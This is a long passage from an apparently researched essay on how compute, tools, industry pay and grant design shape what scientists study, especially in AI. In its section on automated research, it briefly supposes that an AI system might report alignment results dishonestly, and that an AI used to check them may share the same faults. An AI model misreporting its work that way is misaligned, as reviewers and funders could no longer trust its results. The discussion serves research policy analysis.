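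| Change relative to matched researchers | Already in motion sensing | Entered after the launch | Entrants' other papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New co-authors per year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

One of the entrants had worked on sound waves. After Kinect, he developed ways to detect seizures in infants by combining sound and video.

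The entrants' figures are probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis identified them by what they did after the launch. Suppose 1,000 researchers have identical records up to 2010. Over the next four years, for reasons unrelated to Kinect, half of them publish one paper a year and the other half publish three. If every paper has a 5% chance of involving motion sensing, the more productive half will make up about 70% of the entrants. The entrants will publish about 35% more than everyone else, although Kinect has had no effect on anyone's output. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers doesn't remove the problem, since productive people also write more papers on other subjects.

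The results for the established motion-sensing researchers are more reliable, because these researchers were classified by the papers they published before the launch. They changed much less, but they still gained, even though Kinect automated some of the work they had trained to do. Those who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their research the most.

Among authors who appeared in the database for the first time, the share with a motion-sensing paper rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014, which is some separate evidence that new researchers entered the field. But Kinect was one of the most heavily publicised gadgets of its time, and some of these authors may simply have heard about the subject through that publicity.

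Furman and Teodoridis can't separate the effects of publicity, price and automation, though they think automation mattered most because it let novices do work that used to require a specialist. The difference matters to funders because a subsidy would remove the main obstacle if it was price, but if it was skill, they would do better to pay for software that is easy to use.

### Mice with fewer strings attached

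In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, while the Cre-lox technique lets scientists delete a gene in chosen tissues. Academics needed costly licences to use these mice and had to report to DuPont every year. After the NIH reached agreements with the company in 1998 and 1999, researchers only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

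Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. In a 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues counted these citations for 130 kinds of mice covered by the agreements and 2,041 kinds made by other methods or arising naturally. Citations to the first group rose by about 30% relative to the second. The increase was 22% in the first few years and 43% later, so it wasn't just a brief rush to try something new.

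Much of the growth came from new users. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, compared with a statistically uncertain 13% from those who had. The number of keywords that were new to papers citing that mouse rose by 26%, while the number of familiar ones did not increase. The keywords are better evidence that the research became more varied, because a cancer biologist who replaced one engineered mouse with another would count as a new user even if her subject stayed the same.

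Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain at all. Onco mice had been available from a non-profit supplier, but DuPont claimed rights over what researchers later developed with them. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice more than doubled in basic research journals but did not change in applied ones. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals but did not change significantly in basic ones. The Cre-lox result rests on only 28 kinds of mice, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that the terms of access can affect what people study as much as access itself.

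The version of the study published in 2016 found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, even though making a tool cheap could discourage people from inventing the next one.

### Cheap to offer but hard to aim

The $4 million that Myers estimated for moving one specialist would have bought more than 26,000 Kinects. This comparison is too favorable to the tool, because Microsoft had already paid to develop it and expected to recover the cost from gamers. A funder that had to develop a tool itself would get less for its money, but it would still have an advantage over a funder that awards grants, because a tool can help everyone who wants to use it rather than only the winners of a competition.

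The disadvantage is that people may use the tool for something else. After Kinect came out, researchers moved into robotics, virtual reality, malaria diagnosis and educational games. The mice agreements also made research more varied, which was good for biology but wouldn't have satisfied a funder who wanted work on one disease.

Access to a tool therefore steers researchers towards a topic only if the tool is especially useful for that topic or the funder restricts its use. This is a serious problem for funders trying to steer AI research, because the same chips can help a researcher find out whether a model is deceptive or make it better at writing code. If a funder gave every machine learning researcher more computing power with no conditions, most would probably do more of what they were already doing.

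### What different AI experiments require

Most AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Researchers call this processing power "compute". How much they need depends on what they want to do with a model and on its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model is open-weight, and outsiders can run, inspect and modify it on their own machines.

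The table gives rough requirements for a model with 70 billion parameters, using GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Type of work | Rough requirement | Questions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model | An account and a usage budget | Does the model deceive users? Can they trick it into giving dangerous advice? |
| Running an open-weight model | 2 GPUs | Which internal computations produce a behaviour? |
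| Fine-tuning all its parameters | At least 14 GPUs | How does further training change the model? Do its safeguards survive? |
| Training a model from scratch | Hundreds of GPUs or more | How do the original data and training method shape its behaviour? |

The middle rows follow from simple arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two GPUs. A common method of fine-tuning also stores information about how each parameter is changing, so it needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes. Other methods need less memory because they keep the original parameters fixed and train a small number of extra ones, so a few GPUs may be enough.

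For training from scratch, the usual approximation is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose a researcher has four GPUs that can each perform 312 trillion operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. With 20 tokens per parameter, she could train a model with 8 billion parameters in about six months. A model with 70 billion would take her 37 years. Developers often use far more data than this, so the real gap would be wider.

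*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more online. Such a researcher can query models, run fairly large open-weight ones and do some fine-tuning, but she can't retrain a large model to see whether a different method would have made it safer, even if she thinks the question is important.

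### The gap between universities and companies

Companies began to pull ahead in AI research when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) became popular. Ahmed and Wahed found in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) that companies' share of deep learning papers at leading conferences had grown faster since 2012, mostly because of large technology firms. Besiroglu and colleagues reported in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that teams entirely from industry produced about 81% of large-scale models in 2022. Even an academic project that ran on US government supercomputers used less than 1% of the computing power behind the largest industry model. The gap between industry and academia seemed smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories gave more help with funding and computing power.

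By 2024, companies were producing nearly 90% of notable AI models. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found no notable models from academia that year.

Researchers outside the largest projects have also been getting better equipment. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted details of GPUs from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave enough information, the peak speed of the typical hardware rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure equals the combined peak speed of four GPUs of the kind in the example above.

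That is a 14-fold increase in five years. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable models was doubling roughly every five months, which would be about a 4,000-fold increase over the same period. The two figures measure different things, since training compute also depends on how long the GPUs run. But the difference is so large that most researchers must have fallen further behind the leading companies even as their own equipment improved.

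### Whether compute decides what people study

Among the conference papers, Chen and colleagues found the most computing power in those on AI agents, code and language modelling, and less in those on sentence structure or the detection of opinions in text. Papers with industry authors also used more. This fits the view that computing power determines topics, but the influence could run the other way. Someone who decides to study large language models will look for GPUs, perhaps by taking a job at a company.

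Their main result is that compute was only weakly linked to citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84–90% of all the reported GPU power but received only 27–32% of the citations. Having ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. That ranking compares each paper with others on the same topic from the same year, so it doesn't show whether compute influenced the choice of topic. A researcher with little compute could write a highly cited paper on a topic that needs little and still have wanted to work on one that needs more. The data also leave out papers that nobody had enough compute to write.

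Reporting was also incomplete, as only 38.5% of the papers gave both the model and the number of GPUs, and Chen and colleagues could not see how long anyone had used them. Hao and colleagues found a clearer relationship in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covers research on large, general-purpose models. Institutions with access to faster computing published more papers and tended to receive more citations, especially in industry. Hao and colleagues found that total processing speed mattered more than the number of GPUs, while Chen and colleagues found more consistent results for the number of GPUs than for how new they were. Neither study shows what would happen if the same researcher had more computing power.

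In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before they had chips that could run large ones quickly. Those chips, called GPUs, were designed for video games, as Kinect was. Hooker's evidence is historical, and we can't know which neglected ideas would have done well on different machines. But it suggests that a funder who offers GPUs will favour research that runs well on them. A theorist working out what it would mean for an AI system to share a person's aims may instead need two years free from other work.

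Open-weight models should have an effect like that of the mice agreements. Once a company publishes a model, a student can study its internal computations without asking permission, and the company can't take back downloaded copies. Open-weight models also raise new questions, such as whether someone can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. No study of how these models affect topic choice is as careful as the one on mice. Researchers could do such a study by comparing papers that used newly released models with papers that used similar models that stayed closed. They would have to account for companies choosing which models to release and for popular releases attracting attention anyway.

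### Who offers access, and on what terms

The main US public scheme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre, which is working out how a permanent version should run. The NSF also funds ACCESS, which allocates time on shared computers for all kinds of research. Newcomers can make small requests, which ACCESS approves quickly, while larger requests go through a competition. ACCESS's current funding is due to end in 2027.

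Free computing doesn't necessarily reach the researchers who have the least. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also have more researchers, so some concentration is expected. But Allen and Taufer question whether researchers elsewhere know how to use the systems. They also point out that extra GPUs don't give researchers with heavy teaching loads the time they lack. Kinect spread quickly partly because a novice could use it without special training or a long application.

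Companies also offer access. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give outside researchers free credits for their models. These credits mainly help with the kind of work in the first row of the table. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Recipients spend the credits on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, so they don't need many GPUs of their own.

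At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, $50,000 would pay for four GPUs for more than eight months. This would double a typical academic's equipment during that time, and a funder could make 80 such grants for $4 million. The credits don't cover salaries, so they are most useful to someone who already has a position and wants to do the work. A student without a stipend would also need cash. Some alignment fellowships provide both.

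### Letting the donor choose the questions

A company that gives away access can influence what researchers study. Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models, and the first group of topics in its announcement is about making such models safer to release. One of these topics is whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones. A good answer would help the public, but it would also help the company defend its business.

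The announcement invites work that could produce bad news as well as good, including studies of the worst harm a model could do after release and of how narrow training can cause bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. It says negative results would be useful and researchers can propose topics not on the list. But the choice of tool may narrow the research more than the list does, because credits for a fine-tuning service don't help anyone examine another company's closed model or ask whether companies should be training such models at all.

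The Onco mice are some of the best evidence for taking this objection seriously. Academics could get these mice before the agreement, but DuPont's claims on later discoveries seem to have kept many academics away from applied research. A donor of computing power could have a similar effect by requiring approval before publication or keeping the right to cancel the credits. Even without such terms, a researcher who depends on one company for her next experiment has a reason not to embarrass it.

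Public computing schemes avoid the commercial conflict of interest, but officials also favour some subjects over others. Researchers would be freer to choose their topics if they could get compute from several sources, or if donors gave them money to spend with any provider. Donors would then have less control over what is studied, which is a drawback only if they were right about what needed studying.

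### When money buys machine labour

Kinect automated tasks that used to need a specialist. If AI systems can carry out whole research projects, a funder could buy work on its chosen topic by paying for the compute, without persuading anyone to change fields. The switching costs in the earlier rule would hardly matter, because an AI system has no old laboratory or reputation to give up. The direction of research would depend much more on who could pay for the compute.

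People would still have to decide which questions were worth asking and whether the answers were right. Suppose an automated project costs $500 in compute, and checking it takes $4,500 worth of a qualified person's time. With $1 million, a funder could pay for 200 checked projects. If the compute became free, it could pay for only 222.

Results could be especially hard to check in alignment research. If an AI system reports that a method makes models honest, the reviewer has to consider whether the report is honest, and another AI system used to check it may share the same faults. Some results are easier to check, such as a mathematical proof or a flaw that anyone can reproduce, and a funder could pay for many more of these. This might draw research towards questions whose answers are easy to check and away from harder ones that matter more. For the harder questions, the funder would still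 need experienced people and have to persuade some of them to leave other work.

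## The view that industry pay sets the direction of AI research

Many experienced machine learning researchers work for technology companies, which can pay far more than universities. Some economists and policy researchers worry that companies therefore decide what most of the field studies, by hiring researchers and then telling them what to work on. If so, foundation grants can reach only the minority who remain at universities.

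There is good evidence that researchers have moved into companies. It is harder to tell whether the move changes what they study, because they publish much less afterwards.

### Where AI researchers work and what they earn

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The gap between top pay in industry and in academia also widened greatly.

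| Annual earnings, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% of AI researchers in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

The pay gap between industry and universities was probably wider at the top than these figures show, because the industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. Most researchers faced a much smaller gap. In 2011–2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged about $113,000 and $77,000.

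These records end in 2021, before ChatGPT set off a new round of competition for researchers. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one researcher a package worth $250 million. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) use that offer to argue that scientific institutions should stop competing for star researchers and build collaborative teams around a mission. But one extraordinary reported offer is weak evidence of what most AI researchers earn.

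Grants are a poor way to compete with salaries. If a leading professor values a grant dollar at 10 cents of personal income, as in the earlier example, a funder would have to give her $15 million a year in grants to match an extra $1.5 million in pay.

New graduates have also moved toward industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after finishing fell from about 61% to 47%. The share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%. That list leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most prominent employers of AI researchers today.

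Companies account for a smaller share of published AI research than of AI researchers. According to Akcigit and colleagues, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same two decades, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) had already described industry's growing dominance of both the resources for AI research and its results. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

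### Who leaves, and what their students lose

Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. If that 2021 rate held, about half of a group of young academics would leave within ten years. Some return to academia, but about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

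Companies seem to recruit some of the most promising people. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and two colleagues found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier cites a 2025 model's estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. If veterans almost never move, the ratio could be this high even though few of the younger researchers leave. For example, if one in 2,000 veterans left each year, 5% of the younger group would.

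A professor's departure can also affect students who never met her. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin counted 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. Gofman and Jin then looked at how many students from each university later founded AI companies.

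When Gofman and Jin's measure of tenured departures was one standard deviation higher four to six years before a class graduated, that class produced nearly 5% fewer AI founders, and those founders raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, perhaps because those students had already learned from the departing professors. Other information technology startups from the same universities were not similarly affected, so a general decline at those universities is an unlikely explanation. Gofman and Jin think the students learned less about AI.

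This evidence is about startups, not research topics, so it is only indirect evidence about the direction of research. It suggests that hiring away a professor can reduce the number of people able to enter her subject later. A company that hires one of the few professors who supervise alignment students might get several years of good alignment research from her, while her university stops training people to continue it.

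### What students train for

Students who hope to work in industry have a reason to choose topics that companies want. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of working for one of the six large firms, an increase of about 7% over the average. AI papers predicted academic jobs less well than papers in other areas of computer science.

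This could mean that companies reward AI papers, or that students who already wanted company jobs wrote more of them. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, job histories and personal characteristics.

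Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. If a job at a top firm paid $200,000 a year more than the alternative (an invented figure), a 5-point increase would be worth $10,000 a year in expected pay, which is a lot to someone on a doctoral stipend.

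However, the accepted and rejected authors had all written AI papers, so the comparison shows what a student gains by getting an AI paper accepted, not what she gains by choosing AI over, say, databases. It also doesn't show that students know about the reward and choose their topics accordingly. That seems likely in a field where companies sponsor the main conferences and recruit at them, but the researchers in these studies didn't ask the students.

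### Persuading a professor and reassigning an employee

Once a researcher works for a company, her managers can change her topic without offering her anything. A professor who ignores a call for proposals keeps her job and her present research. An employee who refuses a new assignment may have to find another job. In simplified form, she will accept the change if

w − D ≥ A

where w is her pay, D is the sum that would compensate her for the less attractive work, and A is the value to her of the best job elsewhere. Suppose she earns $400,000 and her best alternative is worth $300,000. She will accept any reassignment that she dislikes by less than $100,000 a year, and the company won't have to raise her pay.

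The company also bears much of the cost of switching topics. It pays her salary while she learns, already owns the equipment, and can move her colleagues with her. Few research grants cover any of this.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. By comparison, a typical NIH funding call would pay for the first year of only five to seven projects. But Anthropic's figure is self-reported, and it covers engineers, whose skills probably transfer to security more easily than a scientist's specialist knowledge transfers to a new field. It is also better evidence of how quickly a company can move people than of how well they do afterwards.

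A company can just as easily move people back. The topic changes Myers measured lasted about as long as the grants, but a manager who needs engineers for a product launch could reverse a reassignment within weeks.

Competition between employers limits this power. If a rival would pay the researcher in the example $390,000 for work she likes as much as her present job, she will leave over any change she would give up more than $10,000 to avoid. The bidding that draws researchers out of universities may therefore give the best of them more say over their work at companies. But competition protects an unusual topic only if at least one employer wants it studied, and companies that sell similar products may all want the same research.

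Pay matters less to people's choice of topic once they have joined a company. A company could pay the same salary to someone who studies how models deceive users and to someone who makes models faster. It would still determine how much of each kind of research took place by choosing how many jobs to create on each team.

### What companies let researchers publish

Researchers who move to companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year, relative to those who had changed universities, and had more than six times as many patents. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so a general tendency to move doesn't explain the difference. But those who chose industry may already have wanted to work on products.

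Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall when they compared people who joined the six large firms with people who took tenure-track posts. They estimate that the moves deprive the public of about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science each year. They treat these figures with caution because some people may have written more than usual while trying to get hired, in which case their output would have fallen anyway.

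Researchers who publish fewer papers may still be doing as much research, if their employers keep the discoveries secret, or they may be building products. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* describes a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, which argues that large companies may also hire some people mainly to stop rivals from hiring them. If Wu and Qian are right, high pay sometimes removes people from research altogether. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* introduces their paper with the economist Ronald Coase's remark that economists who don't understand a business practice tend to look for a monopoly explanation.

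Companies have had reasons to publish their research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) mentions that publishing helps to attract talent, and that the technology giants worked in neighbouring markets and did not compete directly. The second reason has weakened now that several of them sell rival language models.

A company may also object to a particular paper. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) discusses the case of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics. She lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper still came out the following year, but colleagues who watched the dispute may have become more careful about what they studied, and publication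 counts would not show how many did.

### Whether companies narrow the range of topics

Companies could leave the mix of topics unchanged if they hired people from every part of AI and let them continue their research. Klinger and colleagues tested whether company research is narrower than university research. They used software to identify the topics in a large online archive of AI papers and measured how diverse the topics were.

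One common measure of diversity is

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is a topic's share of the papers. It gives the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. If universities divide their papers equally among four topics, their score is 0.75. If companies put 70% of theirs into one topic and 10% into each of the others, they score 0.48.

Klinger and colleagues found, using several measures, that research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, the ethical and social implications of AI, and uses in areas such as health. Diversity across the field had stopped growing.

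Miserocchi and colleagues followed individual researchers over time, so their results come closer to showing a change of direction. Five years after a move to one of the six large firms, a researcher's AI papers had fallen by about 46% and her other computer science papers by about 65%, compared with people who took tenure-track jobs. A researcher who had been publishing five of each over some period would now publish about 2.7 AI papers and 1.8 others, raising AI's share of her papers from half to about 60%. That shift is noticeable but not a complete change of subject, and the results don't show which topics within AI researchers dropped.

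The employer may not have caused even this shift. Companies may hire people who were already giving up their other subjects. They may also be more willing to let researchers publish on AI than on subjects closer to a product, in which case a researcher's publications would change more than her research.

It is also unclear whether a company job makes anyone's research less original. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and influential after they move. Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that citations rose temporarily after the move. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, discussed by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that company papers as a whole are cited more than academic ones. These results can all be true if companies hire people whose work is already highly cited and whose influence then declines.

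Narrowing can be sensible when one approach works much better than the others. Klinger and colleagues feared that researchers were committing to deep learning too early, given its unreliability and its need for large amounts of data. Progress since 2020 has made that commitment look wiser, though we can't know what the neglected methods would have achieved with similar investment. One advantage for alignment is that researchers who move into deep learning probably move closer to the problems alignment researchers study, because the most capable systems are built with deep learning.

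### Company money inside universities

Companies can also influence people who stay at universities, by paying for fellowships, joint projects and part-time jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The records miss most consulting income, so the true share was probably higher.

Academics disagree about whether part-time arrangements with AI companies are becoming rarer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let established academics keep their university posts and keep training graduate students. An academic at New York University said intense competition for talent had reduced such arrangements, while other professors had seen no change. A shift from shared posts to full-time industry jobs would leave students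 with fewer supervisors even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies funded university research partly to look responsible, find sympathetic scientists and influence the questions scientists asked. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies use research funding in similar ways. Klinger and colleagues cite a similar claim by Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry and former Google employee, that corporate investment has "captured" academic researchers and skewed their agendas.

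One objection to the tobacco comparison is that tobacco companies used research to cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people, whereas much company funding in AI pays for ordinary technical work, and some pays for studies of what could go wrong with the companies' own systems. Another is that two industries may fund academics in similar ways without having similar effects. Companies also presumably choose people whose work they already like, so good evidence that funding affects topics would have to compare funded researchers with rejected applicants.

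A sponsor can shift a field's focus without changing what any professor chooses to study. Suppose 50 professors work on making models more capable and 50 on the harm models cause, and each has one student. If a company pays for a second student for each professor in the first group, 100 students will work on capability and 50 on harm, though every professor could truthfully say that the money had not influenced her choice of topic.

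### Other reasons to join a company

Pay rose at the same time as several other things that could attract researchers. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, after faster chips and a huge collection of labelled images had made such networks practical. Akcigit and colleagues think this raised the expected value of AI research and led companies to compete for the few people who could do it. The promise of the subject may therefore have both raised pay and drawn in researchers, who might have moved into deep learning even at university salaries.

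Companies also offered much more computing power than universities could. Gofman and Jin mention large datasets and the chance to apply an idea at scale as further attractions. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the companies' lead to data and computing power as well as talent. Because a researcher who moves to a company usually gets the salary, the equipment and a new manager at the same time, employment records can show that her work changed after the move, but not which of the three changed it.

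A study of competing job offers, like Stern's of biologists, could help separate the effects of pay, computing power and freedom to choose a topic if the offers differed in all three. Stern's result suggests that some people would choose the freedom over higher pay. The New York University academic told Fortune that he had received many industry offers but that his university commitments came first.

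After the conference accepted their paper, male students became more likely to join a top firm but no more likely to get a tenure-track post. Female students became more likely to get a tenure-track post but no more likely to join a top firm. If pay alone determined which jobs students took, both groups should have become more likely to join a top firm. The difference may reflect the students' preferences or the offers they received, and the records can't show which.

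Researchers who join a company may still work on alignment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ alignment researchers, who can often study models and training methods that outsiders can't access. Companies have a commercial interest in some of this work, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. They have less reason to pay for research that might show a profitable model shouldn't be released. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do longer-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons, though they don't test this with their data.

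A funder who wants such work done outside companies can't outbid them for the highest-paid 1%, but may not need to. The average difference in pay between men in industry and men in universities is $65,000 a year, so $4 million would cover it for about 15 researchers for four years. Industry pay has probably risen since those figures were collected, so the same money would now cover fewer people. It would cover more if they were willing to accept somewhat less pay in return for choosing their own questions.

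## How the size, length and freedom of a grant change choices

A funder with $4 million could make two grants of $2 million or 40 of $100,000. It could also choose whether the grants last two years or ten, and whether researchers must stick to one project or can change their plans. Existing grants are too similar to show what difference these choices make. At large US universities the median grant is $300,000 over three years, and very few last longer than six. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, therefore asked professors about hypothetical grants.

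### What professors say they would do with the money

The survey went to about 132,000 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities, and Myers and Tham analysed 4,175 replies, from fields ranging from engineering to history. Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research. The grant's value ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years) were set at random. From a list of five changes the grant would make possible, the professor then picked the two most important.

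The last two columns of the table apply Myers and Tham's estimates to the whole range of grants they offered.

| Change | Professors choosing it | Effect of $2 million instead of $100,000 | Effect of ten years instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% | +8 points | +3 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +5 points | +2 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −7 points | −9 points |
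| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −5 points | +1 point |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | −1 point | +3 points |

Larger grants made professors somewhat less likely to choose new directions and more likely to expand ongoing projects. After Myers and Tham correct for running ten tests, only the effects on speed and the effect of money on ongoing projects are statistically clear, so the fall in new directions may be due to chance. The fall also doesn't mean that professors would do less new work with more money, because someone with $2 million might start a new project and double the size of an old one, but name only the second as a main change.

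One possible reason for the pattern is that new projects need people who are hard to find, such as a postdoc who already knows the subject. A professor can try out an idea with a little money, but she can't spend $2 million on it without staff. The professors' spending plans fit this explanation, since with larger grants they would devote a bigger share to their own salary and training and a smaller share to paying other people. But they may instead have felt that their own time was the scarcest resource.

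On Myers and Tham's estimates, about 36% of professors given $100,000 would make new directions a priority, compared with 31% of those given $2 million. The number of grants matters much more than this difference. If a funder split $2 million into 20 small grants, about seven professors would prioritize new directions. If it made one large grant, there would be a 31% chance that the recipient would. The small grants might pay for much smaller changes, though, and $100,000 won't cover much in a laboratory that needs new equipment.

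Longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among tenured professors, who hold permanent posts. Doubling a grant's length raised their chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more than it did for untenured professors. An assistant professor who faces a tenure decision in three years has little use for money guaranteed in year eight.

### What an extra year is worth

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. An anonymous donor offered each professor a choice between two grants. The professor saw the length of both but the value of only the shorter one, and stated the value that would make the longer one equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant was worth $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors said the longer one, which lasted eight years, would have to be worth $607,000 to match it.

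To turn the answers into a price, Myers and Tham assumed that a professor values a grant according to

value = A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the number of years and γ measures how much the amount matters relative to the time. They estimated γ at 0.77, which means that the average professor would give up about $57,000 for an extra year. When they left out the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time, the figure fell to about $34,000. With γ at 0.77, someone offered $1 million over four years would accept no less than about $810,000 over eight.

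This is a problem for funders who hope to offer longer grants by making them smaller. In 2015 an NIH institute introduced a grant that lasted about 30% longer than its usual ones but gave researchers 10–20% less in total. According to the formula, the average professor would have accepted a cut of only about 8% for the extra time. The new grant also gave researchers more freedom, which the formula leaves out. Some researchers welcomed the trade, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

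Professors' preferences varied, so a grant's terms will affect who applies. Myers and Tham think this selection effect probably matters more than any change in how the winners work. They estimate that giving a professor the NIH's longer, smaller grant instead of its standard one would change her chance of choosing any one of the five strategies by only about one percentage point.

The grants were hypothetical, so the professors had nothing at stake when they answered. They could easily promise riskier research and then use a real grant to continue their current work. Taking risks also sounds admirable, so the 53% figure is probably too high. The comparisons between grants are more reliable, because professors had the same reason to overstate their willingness to take risks whether they imagined $100,000 or $2 million.

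Only about 3% of the professors contacted completed the survey, though they resembled the others in publications and grants. Their stated salaries mostly matched public records where these existed, which suggests they answered honestly but doesn't show that they could predict their own behaviour. "Less related to your current work" could mean a different protein or a different discipline, so the answers can't be used to measure how far professors would move from their current topics.

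### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US research organisation, gives some biomedical scientists long and flexible funding. In the 1990s it typically appointed them for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It has since lengthened its grants to seven years. The scientists stayed at their universities and could drop a failing idea without asking permission, because HHMI funded "people, not projects". If HHMI did not renew an appointment, it kept paying for two more years so that the scientist could look for other money without closing the laboratory.

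The NIH's standard grant lasts three to five years and pays for a particular set of experiments. Scientists have some freedom to depart from the plan they proposed. The geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects, and in 1980 reviewers urged him to drop the one on altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into that project anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. But he thought the NIH would have ended his funding if he hadn't produced strong results before the grant came up for renewal.

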